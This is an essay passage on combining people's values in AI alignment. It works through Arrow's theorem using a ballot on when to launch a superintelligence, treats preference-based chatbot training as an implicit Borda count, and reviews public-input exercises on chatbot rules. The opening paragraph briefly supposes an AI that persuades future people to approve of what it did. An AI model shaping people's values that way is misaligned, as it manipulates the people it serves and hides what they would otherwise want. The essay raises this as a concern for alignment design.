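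Measuring what future people will want is harder still. A designer could ask living people to imagine what their descendants will want, or extrapolate from past changes in opinion. Someone who tried either method in 1926 would probably have guessed wrong about our views on marriage or animals. A powerful AI system adds another problem, because its advice may help shape later people's values. If it predicts that they will approve of what it does and then persuades them to, the prediction will come true, but nobody will have learned what they would otherwise have wanted.

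### One hundred ballots and three winners

Even if designers knew everyone's views, the result could depend on how they combined them. For example, if 100 people ranked three plans for launching a superintelligence, different ways of combining their rankings could select different plans.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Launch now | Wait one year | Wait ten years |
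| 35 | Wait ten years | Wait one year | Launch now |
| 25 | Wait one year | Wait ten years | Launch now |

Three familiar methods give three different winners:

- **Most first choices:** launching now wins with 40 votes.
- **Run-off:** waiting one year has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its 25 supporters move to waiting ten years, which beats launching now by 60 to 40.
- **Head-to-head contests:** waiting one year beats launching now by 60 to 40 and beats waiting ten years by 65 to 35, so it wins.

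Nobody changed their mind between the three counts. Designers who promised only that their system would follow the majority could have justified any of these plans.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of this kind is free of serious faults. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. It shows that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

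1. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
3. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Counting first choices fails the second condition. It puts launching now ahead of waiting ten years, by 40 to 35, but if waiting one year were not on the ballot, waiting ten years would win by 60 to 40. Head-to-head contests meet the second condition but can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank launching now first, then waiting one year, then waiting ten. Another third rank one year first, then ten, then launching now. The last third rank ten years first, then launching now, then one year, perhaps because they think a short pause would only help rivals catch up. Majorities then prefer now to one year, one year to ten years, and ten years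 to now.

Collective decisions can still be meaningful despite the theorem. If people agree that the options form a line from the shortest wait to the longest, and everyone prefers plans closer to their own favourite, head-to-head contests do not produce circles. The 100 ballots in the table fit this pattern. Designers can also escape the theorem by measuring how strongly people care, as utilitarians do when they add up well-being, but they then need a scale for comparing different people's preferences. Such a scale is hard to build even for people who can answer questions, and for future people someone else would have to guess every number.

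Who is represented can matter more than the method used to combine their rankings. If 31 proxies for future people joined the 100 voters, and all of them ranked waiting ten years first, waiting one year second and launching now last, waiting ten years would win under all three methods. Whoever appointed the proxies would, in effect, have chosen the plan.

### Public input into model rules

Companies that train chatbots already combine people's values, typically by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons the training data do not record, this procedure amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place one. In the example, waiting one year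 would win with 125 points, ahead of waiting ten years with 95 and launching now with 80. Developers may therefore be using a voting rule they never chose, one that fails Arrow's second condition.

In a 2024 paper on social choice and AI alignment, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues urged developers to decide deliberately who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine conflicting answers. These decisions are close to Baum's three choices, applied to systems that millions of people use.

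In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The organisers kept rules that had support across groups with different opinions and trained a test model on them. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its rules for its models and changed some of those rules.

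Both exercises gave more living people a say, but neither gave future people a separate vote. A participant could have proposed that the model consider later generations. That proposal would have counted as one living adult's opinion and dropped out if too few others shared it. The weight given to future people's interests would have depended entirely on how much the participants cared about them.

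Organisers could ask some participants to play the part of people born later, as in Kamijo's experiment. They could also have a language model imitate a citizen of 2150. This would be cheap but unreliable, because the model's answers would depend on text written before 2150 and on how its developer trained it. If an AI company asked its own model, in this role, whether to launch the next one, the company's staff would have indirectly shaped the answer.

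Alternatively, a company could fix a few protections without a vote, such as a rule that its models must never help anyone seize permanent power. This would be the kind of predetermined ethical view that public input was supposed to replace, although later people might well be grateful for it. The company could leave its other rules open to regular revision, so that people who are children today could change them as adults. Revision requires the least guesswork about what later people will want, but it helps them only if they are born and the systems in use by then still accept correction.
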